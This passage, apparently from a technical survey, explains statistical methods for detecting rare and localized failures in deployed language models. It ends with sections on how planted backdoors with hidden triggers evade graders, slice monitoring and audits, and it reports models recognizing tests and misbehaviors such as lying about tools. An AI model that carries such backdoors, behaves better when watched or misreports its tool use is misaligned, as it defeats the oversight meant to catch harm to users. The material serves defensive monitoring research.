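Past good weeks then no longer count in a slice's favor. But every restart creates another chance of a false alarm for an ordinary slice, so the theory guarantees only that false alarms are infrequent. With a limit of 10,000, an ordinary slice runs for at least 10,000 weeks on average before a false alarm.

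Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that no method with a finite average time to its first false alarm can also limit the FDR at every moment the company might choose to report. If no slice ever turns bad and the company reports at the first alarm, every alarm in that report is false, and raising the alarm threshold only delays the report. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of the field, methods that do limit the FDR use thresholds that rise over time, so they can take a very long time to detect late changes.

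As a compromise, Dandapanthula and Ramdas limit the error divided by the expected length of monitoring. To keep the FDR at or below 10% for a report at any time in a year, the company runs e-BH on the e-detectors with q set to 10%/52. This raises the threshold for flagging a slice on its own from 10,000 to 520,000. The e-detector for a slice that turns bad reaches that threshold in about four weeks, however long the slice was good before.

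They compared several methods in simulations of 100 data streams, each producing one measurement per step for 400 steps. In the table, half the streams change after step 100.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm in 400 steps if nothing changes | Average steps to identify 80% of the changed streams |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors, not corrected for the number of streams | 97% | 68 |
| e-BH, FDR limited at each fixed time | 6% | 68 |
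| e-BH, adjusted for the length of monitoring | 3% | 77 |
| Bonferroni, adjusted for the length of monitoring | 3% | 112 |

The second method looks best here, but its guarantee doesn't cover a company that reports at the first alarm. In a similar simulation, a method that applied the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 5% level at every step raised a false alarm in 91% of runs where nothing had changed.

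Stricter limits delay detection only slightly when a slice is clearly bad, because the evidence against it grows exponentially. In the running example, a limit ten times as high adds just over half a week.

### Spending and earning an error budget

E-BH suits a fixed list of slices, but some tests arrive one at a time. A company may test every new version of its model, or every suspicion that a search produces, without knowing how many more will follow. It can then use *alpha-investing*, the method from Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing* that Slice Finder uses. Each test uses up part of the company's error budget, and each alarm restores some of it. Foster and Stine's rules limit the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms, which is not quite the FDR.

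A later family of rules called LORD (levels based on recent discovery) does limit the FDR. Robertson and Wason (2018), in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, give the formula for one version:

cutoff for test i = w₀ × γᵢ + b₀ × (the sum, over all earlier discoveries, of γ for the number of tests since that discovery)

Here w₀ is the starting budget, b₀ is the amount added for each discovery, and w₀ + b₀ can't exceed q. The numbers γ₁, γ₂ and so on get smaller and add up to 1, so they spread the starting budget and each added amount over future tests.

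Suppose q is 10%, w₀ and b₀ are both 5%, and γᵢ is 6/(π²i²). The first four tests have p-value cutoffs of 3.0%, 0.76%, 0.34% and 0.19%. The cutoff for the fifth is 0.12% + 3.04%, or about 3.2%, if the fourth test makes a discovery, and 0.12% if it doesn't. A variant called LORD++ raises later cutoffs by more for every discovery after the first, and another called SAFFRON doesn't lower the cutoff after a test whose p-value is fairly small.

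*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) notes that such a procedure becomes conservative when discoveries are scarce. This makes it a poor choice for testing 1,000 slices of which one is bad. With the same γ and no discoveries, the thousandth test would have a cutoff of 0.000003%, and that slice would need 11 failures to be flagged. LORD is better suited to a shorter series with more frequent discoveries, such as one test per suspected slice.

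The original proof for LORD required independent tests. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends it to tests that are positively related to others nearby in the sequence. Robertson and Wason describe a version that works under any dependence, but its cutoffs depend on how many tests the company has ever run, not just how many since the last discovery.

### Auditing a model for changes in behavior

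Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use an e-process to check whether a model still behaves like an earlier version. Each round works as follows:

1. Send the same prompts to both versions.
2. Score every response between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity.
3. Use a small neural network, trained on the scores from earlier rounds, to bet on how the two versions' new scores will differ. The result of the bet is this round's e-value.
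4. Multiply it into the running product, and raise an alarm if the product reaches 20.

The network replaces the assumed failure rate of 2.5%, so nobody has to predict how the behavior will change. The auditor can also set a tolerance, which lowers each e-value so that small differences don't add up to an alarm.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma, and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs, even after 4,000 prompts. When it compared the translation quality of Llama 3 and the multilingual model Aya-23, about 100 samples were enough to detect a difference in nearly all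 of 32 runs, even with a tolerance that allowed for the effect of adding examples to the prompt.

These changes affected the model's behavior broadly, and Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes. In the running example, a likelihood ratio computed on all the traffic would reach 20 only after about 75 million graded responses, compared with roughly 200 for the bad slice alone. The method can therefore help with localized failures if the company runs it separately in each slice and raises the limit to account for the number of slices.

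Auditors often choose new test cases based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) allows this by testing two opposing hypotheses: that the system has no failure modes, and that the auditor will find one. The system fails the audit if there is evidence against the first hypothesis and passes if there is evidence against the second. An audit can also end without a result. In one experiment, the method detected that a language model pipeline for extracting patients' social circumstances from clinical notes was not robust.

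### Monitoring with a few human labels

An alarm about a change is useful only if the change does harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore proposes monitoring the model's average error and raising an alarm only when a change increases it substantially. The method needs correct labels, which are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this cost with prediction-powered inference, which corrects a grader's labels using a few human ones.

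Their monitor calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. A more accurate grader makes the bound tighter, but the limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the grader is, because new human labels arrive at every step.

In one experiment, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions that became harder from step 200. Each step supplied one correctly labeled answer and 15 unlabeled ones. The average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the labeled answers. The average alarm step varied with the grader, from 450 for GPT-4.1 to 509 for the weakest. The monitor was only modestly faster, and most experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

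A software tutorial, GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, compares such a monitor with the common practice of calculating a new confidence interval every week. It simulates an assistant with a hallucination rate of 28% and an alarm threshold of 30%. Each week a grader checks 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. Over 50 weeks in which the rate stayed the same, the weekly intervals raised false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, and the monitor raised none. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The monitor raised an alarm in week 38, when the rate was already about 55%.

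Part of this delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. If a slice failed 0.5% of the time for a year and 2.5% of the time after that, its average failure rate would take more than 17 weeks from the increase to pass 1%, even with perfect measurement. A company that wants to catch sudden failures should restart the average regularly or use an e-detector.

### Comparing incoming prompts with normal traffic

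One can also monitor the prompts instead of the responses. A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data plausibly come from the same distribution. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares a batch of incoming prompts with a reference set known to contain no attacks. The comparison uses the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

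The test was developed because repeated attempts at a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, can evade filters that examine one prompt at a time. It did significantly better than standard two-sample tests on a dataset of jailbreaks for Llama 3. It also reports which internal features differ, and these separated the jailbreaks into direct requests and requests wrapped in a longer setup.

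Two related methods are examples of such tests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a method for detecting people who try to copy a model by sending it many queries. The method converts queries to embeddings, measures the distance between each batch and batches of normal queries, and sets its alarm threshold using normal queries alone. It measures the false-alarm rate on a separate set of normal queries. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) describes a method for detecting malicious coding requests and tests it with two sets of 200 malicious prompts. At best, a contaminated batch scored higher than a clean one about 98% of the time.

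A threshold set for a single batch doesn't account for repeated testing. If a company tested a new batch every hour with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would get about 88 false alarms a year. These tests also react to harmless changes, such as a new customer with unusual questions, and they can't detect when a model starts to misbehave on the same prompts as before. They are therefore more useful for deciding where to grade more responses than for showing that a slice is bad.

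### When the grader, the traffic or the model changes

An e-process for failure rates guarantees few false alarms only if ordinary slices fail at the assumed rate or less. A grader's mistakes can break this assumption, and because the evidence accumulates, even a small error can eventually cause an alarm. The earlier grader flags 1.4% of responses in an ordinary slice, 3.2% in the bad slice and 4.4% in the misgraded one. With e-values based on the first two rates, the e-process would reach 10,000 in about three weeks for the misgraded slice and about seven weeks for the bad slice.

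Replacing the grader can cause false alarms in many slices at once. If a new version wrongly flagged 2% of good responses instead of 1%, e-BH would flag about a third of all slices within five weeks, even though the model hadn't changed. The company should run both versions on the same set of past responses before switching. It could also compare each slice with the rest of that week's traffic instead of with a fixed rate, which would largely cancel out changes that affect all slices equally.

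Repeated prompts can also inflate the product, because the formula counts every response as new evidence. If one user sent the same prompt ten times and the model failed each time, the failures would multiply the product by 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. Counting each user or prompt only once per slice would prevent this.

*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that an e-process built from one slice's data may also lose its guarantee when results from other slices influence the decision to stop. The guarantee still holds if new responses, given their prompts, don't depend on anything that happened earlier. A server fault that hit one slice this week and another the next would violate this condition, because results in the first slice would help predict results in the second.

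When the model changes, evidence from the old version may not describe the new one. It makes sense to keep the old product as a record and start a new one at 1 with each release. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the company has to divide its error budget among the releases. Customers who use a model over the internet may not know when to restart. Gao, Liang and Guestrin point out that providers may alter a model to cut costs or add functions, possibly without notice, and propose a two-sample test that compares the model's outputs with those of a reference version.

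## How much data a rare failure needs

The company has to collect evidence again for each new version of a model, and it would like to know before release whether that version fails anywhere. The methods so far had some power because the bad slice produces about five failures a week. A rarer failure may not appear in the sample at all, and the company then has to judge what it can conclude from a sample with no failures.

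### The rule of three

Suppose all n graded responses from a slice are good. If the true failure rate is p and the responses are independent, such a clean sample has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

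p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no deaths or complications. The rule works well for samples of more than 30.

A slice with 200 clean responses therefore has an upper limit on its failure rate of 3/200, or 1.5%, which is three times the ordinary rate. A slice that fails 1% of the time would have no failures in a week of 200 responses about 13% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.5% takes 600 clean responses, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

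The rule assumes a perfect grader. If the grader catches only 30% of the misbehavior in a slice, the upper limit after 200 responses without a flag is 5%. The rule also covers only one slice, chosen in advance, whereas about 370 ordinary slices have no flags in any given week. For limits that hold in all 1,000 slices at once, the company can replace the 5% error probability with 5%/1,000, as in a Bonferroni correction. The logarithm is then about −9.9, so the rule of three becomes a rule of ten, and the upper limit after 200 responses without a flag is about 5% even with a perfect grader.

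Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule within subgroups, such as age groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that doing so can make side effects nobody observed in trials look more common than they are. Similarly, a slice with 50 clean responses has a limit of 6% because it has little data, so the limit is no reason to think the slice is worse than others.

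An upper limit doesn't show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing two hypotheses, one with a given failure rate and one with half that rate. For 520 prompts, the size of the safety benchmark AdvBench, a clean result has very different value at different rates:

- If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, it lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14.
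- If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers the odds by less than a quarter.

Even one failure among the 520 prompts favors the lower rate in the first case, because a 1% rate would produce about five. For failures rarer than about 0.0014%, a benchmark of 100,000 prompts without a failure reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by less than half. Kaur concludes that testers should look for procedures that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful attack is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure at the 0.1% rate.

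### Slice size times failure rate

A company that samples at random from all its traffic gets few responses from a small slice. The share of all responses that show the failure is the slice's share of traffic multiplied by the failure rate within the slice. For the bad slice, this is 0.1% × 2.5%, or one response in 40,000. By the rule of three, the company would need about 120,000 random responses for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

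| Slice's share of traffic | Failure rate within it | Share of all responses | Random responses needed | Of these, from the slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 1,200 | 120 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.025% | 12,000 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.0025% | 120,000 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 6,000 | 6 |
| 0.001% | 50% | 0.0005% | 600,000 | 6 |

In the third row, someone who knew which slice to examine could grade 120 responses instead of 120,000, so most of the grading effort comes from not knowing where to look.

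The table also assumes that this kind of failure never occurs elsewhere, so one sighting is enough to reveal it. In the running example, ordinary slices fail too, so a random sample of 120,000 responses would contain three failures from the bad slice and about 600 from the others.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tests an unreleased model on real traffic:

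1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehavior in these responses.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each known or newly found kind. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

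The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. It excluded conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise customers, from developers using OpenAI's API, and with attached files. It could therefore miss a failure that occurs only in the excluded conversations, however large the sample.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The table shows four of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

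| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers fixed these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at its real rates. They compared the forecasts with two alternatives. The first was OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which had provoked misbehavior in the past. Among the categories both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts correctly predicted seven.

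The second alternative was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Overall, the simulation did no better than this no-change forecast. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did best on larger changes, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these categories, but nobody can identify them beforehand.

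The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own real conversations. Large errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect a problem in the software they used to generate responses, which they have since fixed.

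Tools are a harder problem because a coding agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed, and an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools' replies. A GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool replies and read-only network access, that rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

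Outside auditors have no access to such traffic, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

### Models that recognize a test

Real conversations have another advantage over written tests, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. A clean test result would then be misleading however large the sample. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2.

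| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 detector classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that its alignment is being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In the simulation, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. These results don't show how much a model changes its behavior when it recognizes a test. The second and third measures also work only if the model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behavior.

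### The smallest failure the audit can find

For new kinds of misbehavior there is no forecast to check, so the researchers calculated how common a new kind would have to be for the audit to find it. They made four choices:

- The sample has about 700,000 responses.
- The audit must see a new kind of misbehavior at least ten times.
- There are at most ten new kinds.
- The chance of missing any kind above the limit is at most 5%.

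Dividing 5% by ten, as in a Bonferroni correction, allows a 0.5% chance of missing each kind. An average of ten sightings isn't enough for this, since chance would push the actual number below ten in 46% of samples. With an average of 15, this happens in 7% of samples, and with an average of 20, in 0.5%. The limit is therefore

20 / 700,000 = 0.0029% of responses

A slice with 0.1% of the traffic contributes 700 of these responses. The failure rate within the slice has to be 20/700, or about 2.9%, for 20 of them to show the failure. In a slice with 1% of the traffic, a rate of 0.29% is enough. The guarantee doesn't cover a slice with less than 0.0029% of the traffic, even if the model fails there every time.

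The bad slice's 2.5% failure rate is just below the limit. If its failures were of a new kind, 98% of audit samples would still contain at least ten of them. An audit would need 4 million responses to guarantee detecting a 0.5% failure rate in a slice of this size.

Allowing for 100 kinds of misbehavior instead of ten would raise the limit only to 0.0034%. The crucial assumption is that the audit never overlooks a kind of misbehavior that appears ten times in its data. Williams and colleagues have one piece of evidence for this: when they simulated the earlier release of GPT-5.1, which introduced calculator hacking, the audit found it. They call this evidence limited because the behavior was relatively common. The automated pipeline in *Catching One in Five* caught only two of nine systematic problems, though it examined a different kind of agent. If an audit recognized 30% of the individual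 cases and still needed to recognize ten, the limit within the slice would rise from 2.9% to 9.5%.

The limit is also higher before a release. The 700,000 responses came from GPT-5.4's real traffic, where the audit found nothing new. To simulate that release, the researchers had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. The same calculation then gives a limit of 0.01% of all traffic, or 10% within the slice, assuming the simulation reproduces the failure at its real rate. If it understated a new failure as badly as it understated calculator hacking, the real rate would have to be about 0.2% of all traffic for the simulated rate to reach that limit. A failure confined to a slice with 0.1% of the traffic would stay below that rate even if it occurred in every response there.

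### Sampling more from rare slices

Williams and colleagues suggest *stratified sampling* for rarer failures. The company divides the traffic into slices, decides how many responses to grade from each, and afterward weights each slice's failure rate by its real share of the traffic:

overall rate = sum over slices of (share of traffic × failure rate in the slice)

The variance of this estimate is the sum over slices of share² × S² / n, where n is the number of responses graded in the slice and S is the standard deviation of a single response, √(p(1 − p)). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that, for a fixed total number of responses, a sum of terms of the form a/n is smallest when each n is proportional to √a. Here √a is share × S. This rule, called *Neyman allocation*, gives more responses to slices that are large or have a failure rate closer to 50%.

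Suppose the company can grade 10,000 responses from three slices of its traffic. The common slice has 90% of the traffic and an expected failure rate of 0.5%, the medium slice has 9.9% of the traffic and an expected rate of 1%, and the rare slice has 0.1% of the traffic and an expected rate of 2.5%.

| Plan | Common | Medium | Rare | Standard error of the overall rate | Chance of seeing a failure in the rare slice |
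|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 9,000 | 990 | 10 | 0.074 points | 22% |
| Neyman | 8,640 | 1,340 | 20 | 0.073 points | 40% |
| Rare slice oversampled | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.078 points | nearly 100% |

Neyman allocation hardly helps with the rare slice, because it is designed to minimize error in the overall rate, and the rare slice barely affects that error. The third plan includes 100 times as many graded responses from the rare slice as the first, and its overall estimate is only about 5% less precise. That loss of precision is well worth accepting for a company that worries about localized failures.

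The results also need to be weighted. If we find 40, 10 and 25 failures under the third plan, the raw failure rate is 75/10,000, or 0.75%. This overstates the problem, because the weighted rate is 90% × 0.5% + 9.9% × 1% + 0.1% × 2.5%, or about 0.55%.

Neyman allocation requires S for every slice, but *TS-Neyman* (2026) points out that analysts must usually estimate it from the same data. When failures are rare, a slice's first 20 responses may all be clean. Its estimated S is then zero, and a rule that relied on this estimate alone would never sample from the slice again. *TS-Neyman* instead chooses each new response by drawing a plausible S for every slice from a probability distribution. While a slice has little data, some of its draws will be high, which leads to more sampling there. A fixed minimum number of responses per slice would be a simpler safeguard.

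A company can use stratified sampling without knowing what the failure looks like, but someone must have chosen to sample the slice where it occurs. The sample also can't be larger than the slice's traffic. If a slice gets 50 requests a week, the company can grade all 50, but to get more data it has to wait or write its own prompts.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A failure can also be rare because the model responds differently each time to the same prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the probability that a query produces a given behavior the query's *elicitation probability*. A query that has never produced the behavior may still have a small elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probabilities in a small test can help predict the even higher ones in a larger deployment.

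The method estimates each test query's elicitation probability p, either from many responses or directly from the model's probabilities for particular words. It converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line forecasts the score of the riskiest query in a larger set.

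As an invented example, suppose that among 1,000 queries the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1% and the tenth riskiest 0.1%. The values of −ln p are 4.6 and 6.9. About one query in 1,000 is as risky as the first and one in 100 as risky as the second, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds. With 10,000 queries, −ln p for the riskiest would be about 3.1, a probability of 4.6%. With 100,000, the probability would be 13%. (This draws the line through two points, whereas the real method fits it to all ten.)

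Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution of scores.

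Another experiment more closely resembles the problem of localized failures. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its purpose, for fields such as sales and medicine. For multiple-choice questions, they then forecast how likely the same model would be to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that gave it more power, under the prompt most likely to cause this. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. For questions where no prompt in the test set had raised the probability above 50%, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

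The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They also depend on the ten riskiest test queries, which vary by chance. This problem is worse when a small slice of traffic behaves unusually. A random sample of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of missing a slice that makes up 0.1% of traffic. The line then depends only on the other queries and doesn't reflect the much riskier group.

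### Making a known failure more common

For a single prompt, *importance sampling* can reduce the number of responses. The idea is to draw responses from a different model that fails more often, and then correct for the difference:

estimated failure rate = average of [1 if the response is a failure, otherwise 0] × (its probability under the real model / its probability under the unsafe model)

Suppose a harmful response has a one in 10,000 chance under the real model and a one in ten chance under the unsafe one. Among 500 responses from the unsafe model, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%, which matches the real model's rate. A sample of 500 responses from the real model would usually contain no harmful ones.

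In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the unsafe model by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state to push it toward harmful answers. Too strong a push produces responses the real model would almost never write, so they use some of the prompts to choose the strength. On five small open models and 313 harmful requests, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used only a tenth to a twentieth as many responses.

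Their results also show that a single response per prompt reveals little. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Failure rates also varied greatly with wording. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure rate of about one in eight million, while a paraphrase of it had a rate of 28%. An accurate rate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the rate across its slice. However, Angell and colleagues predicted the worst failure rates among unseen paraphrases using their estimates for 30% of the paraphrases.

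*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts another classical method, multilevel splitting, which estimates a tiny probability as the product of several larger ones. For example, if a tenth of samples reach the first stage towards a failure, and a tenth of those at each stage reach the next, then a failure at the fourth stage has a probability of 0.01%. The method works with the model's internal states and avoids the probability ratios used in importance sampling, but its results depend on how well a fitted distribution describes those states.

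Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the safety training itself to make failures more common. Their introductory example is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to write secure code for comparing two secret tokens. It fails when it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand responses typically contain no failure. ALE has three steps:

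1. **Amplify.** Compare the probabilities that the models before and after training give to each next word fragment, and push them in the opposite direction to the training. A setting α controls how far. At −1 the result is the trained model, at 0 the original one, and above 0 a model that fails more and more often.
2. **Locate.** Generate unlabeled responses at many values of α and measure how far their probabilities have moved from the original model's. From this, estimate where the failure rate still rises steadily, before it levels off near 100%, and choose a value near the end of that range.
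3. **Estimate.** Label about 1,000 responses at the chosen α. The count gives the failure rate there. The word probabilities of the failed responses show how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, and the method extends this slope back to the two real models.

In the example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at an α of 4.5, a rate of 12.1%. The trained model is 5.5 units away. If the slope were 1.5 (an invented figure), the trained model's failure rate would be 12.1% × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 0.003%. Ordinary sampling would need about 300,000 responses to find ten failures.

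Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with failure rates from very large ordinary samples, and 37 were within a factor of three. The measured rates were as low as about 0.001%. For longer pieces of code, the two worst estimates were about one eighth of the measured rate and five times it. Importance sampling was slightly more accurate on short expressions, where a failure takes only one form. It was much less accurate on some of the longer code, because the amplified model hardly ever wrote the kind of failure that the real model produced. One of its estimates there was about 1% of the measured rate.

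The extrapolation assumes a straight line, which the company can't fully check without the large sample it wants to avoid. All the evidence comes from one small model, fixed prompts and short programs. ALE works only if the training changed how often the failure occurs.

### What the company must know in advance

The methods replace data with prior knowledge, and they differ in which knowledge they need.

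| Method | Must the failure be known? | Must the prompt or slice be known? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | No, if the audit can recognize it | No | Recent conversations and the new model |
| Stratified sampling | No, if the grader can recognize it | The slice | Traffic sorted by slice |
| Forecasting from the riskiest queries | Yes | No, but the test queries must resemble real ones | Many responses per query, or word probabilities |
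| Importance sampling with steering | Yes | The prompt | The model's weights |
| ALE | Yes | The prompt | Word probabilities from two versions of the model |

Importance sampling and ALE would do little for the running example, because the bad slice fails once in 40 responses, which is easy to measure once someone has found the slice. They are more useful for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses to a prompt the company already worries about. For the bad slice, the easiest improvement is to grade more responses from small or suspicious-looking slices, and to use deployment simulation for kinds of failure that nobody has named yet.

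## Failures concealed on purpose

Most of the localized failures described so far were accidents of training. A concealed failure is harder to find because an attacker, a developer or the model itself has deliberately hidden it. The usual example is a *backdoor*, a behavior planted in a model during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to an instruction to do something the attacker has chosen if a certain phrase appears. Each method described above relies on an assumption that a concealed failure can violate.

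### A trigger that matches no slice

Suppose the company's model writes 20 million responses a week, and the company grades a random 1% of them, or 200,000. One input in 100,000 contains a trigger, and the model misbehaves every time. It then misbehaves 200 times a week, and about two of those responses end up in the graded sample.

If the trigger has nothing to do with language, topic or customer type, those two cases fall in two random slices. One extra failure raises a slice's chance of reaching the cutoff of five from 0.35% to about 1.9%, so the slice will probably look ordinary. Waiting a year hardly helps, because each slice gains an average of 0.1 bad acts on top of about 52 ordinary failures. The overall failure rate rises by 0.001 percentage points, and the company would have to grade at its current pace for 19 years before that increase reached twice the standard error.

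Two cases a week would be plenty if the company had a slice for the trigger, so the difficulty is including that slice among the candidates. Two failures in two responses pass the Bonferroni cutoff for 1,000 slices, and the sample contains at least two such cases in 59% of weeks. Each additional failure divides the p-value by 200, so six failures in six responses, which take about three weeks to collect, would pass the cutoff even for a trillion candidates.

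A search could cover every short phrase and still miss some backdoors, because not every trigger is a phrase. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes published backdoors that respond to sentence structure, writing style or statistical patterns spread over many words. If a company blocked one input that triggers such a backdoor, an unlimited number of other inputs would still trigger it.

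### What the other slices no longer reveal

Hierarchical models treat the slices as *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels before seeing any data wouldn't change what anyone expects. This assumption lets a model use the failure rates in 999 slices to help estimate the rate in the last one. It is often reasonable for accidental failures, since a shortage of training data in one language tends to affect several topics at once. But if someone has chosen where a failure occurs and how often, the rates in the other slices contain no information about it.

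When failures are planted, learning from past slices can do harm. Suppose the company has checked 1,000 slices in each of 100 releases and found only one bad slice. It might reasonably conclude that one slice in 100,000 is bad. The earlier mixture prior assumed one in 1,000, and nine failures in 200 responses then meant a 97.6% probability that the slice was bad. With the new rate, the probability is 29%. The company can learn from its record how often accidents happen, but little about how often somebody plants a failure. Related slices can mislead in the same way, because good results in neighboring slices would lower the estimate for the bad one, on top of the usual over-shrinking.

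Concealment affects tests based on p-values less. Their limit on false alarms depends only on how ordinary slices behave, so Bonferroni would still flag the slice with nine failures. Concealment does reduce their power, which the limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee.

### Acts the grader doesn't recognize

The calculations so far assume that the grader recognizes the bad act. If it catches only one in 20, the two cases sampled each week produce about one flag every ten weeks. The company may not know the detection rate is this low, because it measured the grader's sensitivity on ordinary misbehavior. A calibration set of 2,000 random responses has only a 2% chance of including a triggered case. Checking unflagged responses by hand doesn't solve the problem either, because a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one.

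The failure rate can also be too low for an audit to detect. At a rate of one response in 100,000, OpenAI's audit of 700,000 responses would contain seven cases on average and would reach the required ten only 17% of the time. A larger audit can detect lower rates, but no audit can detect every rate. If the model can recognize a test, a clean result is even weaker evidence.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

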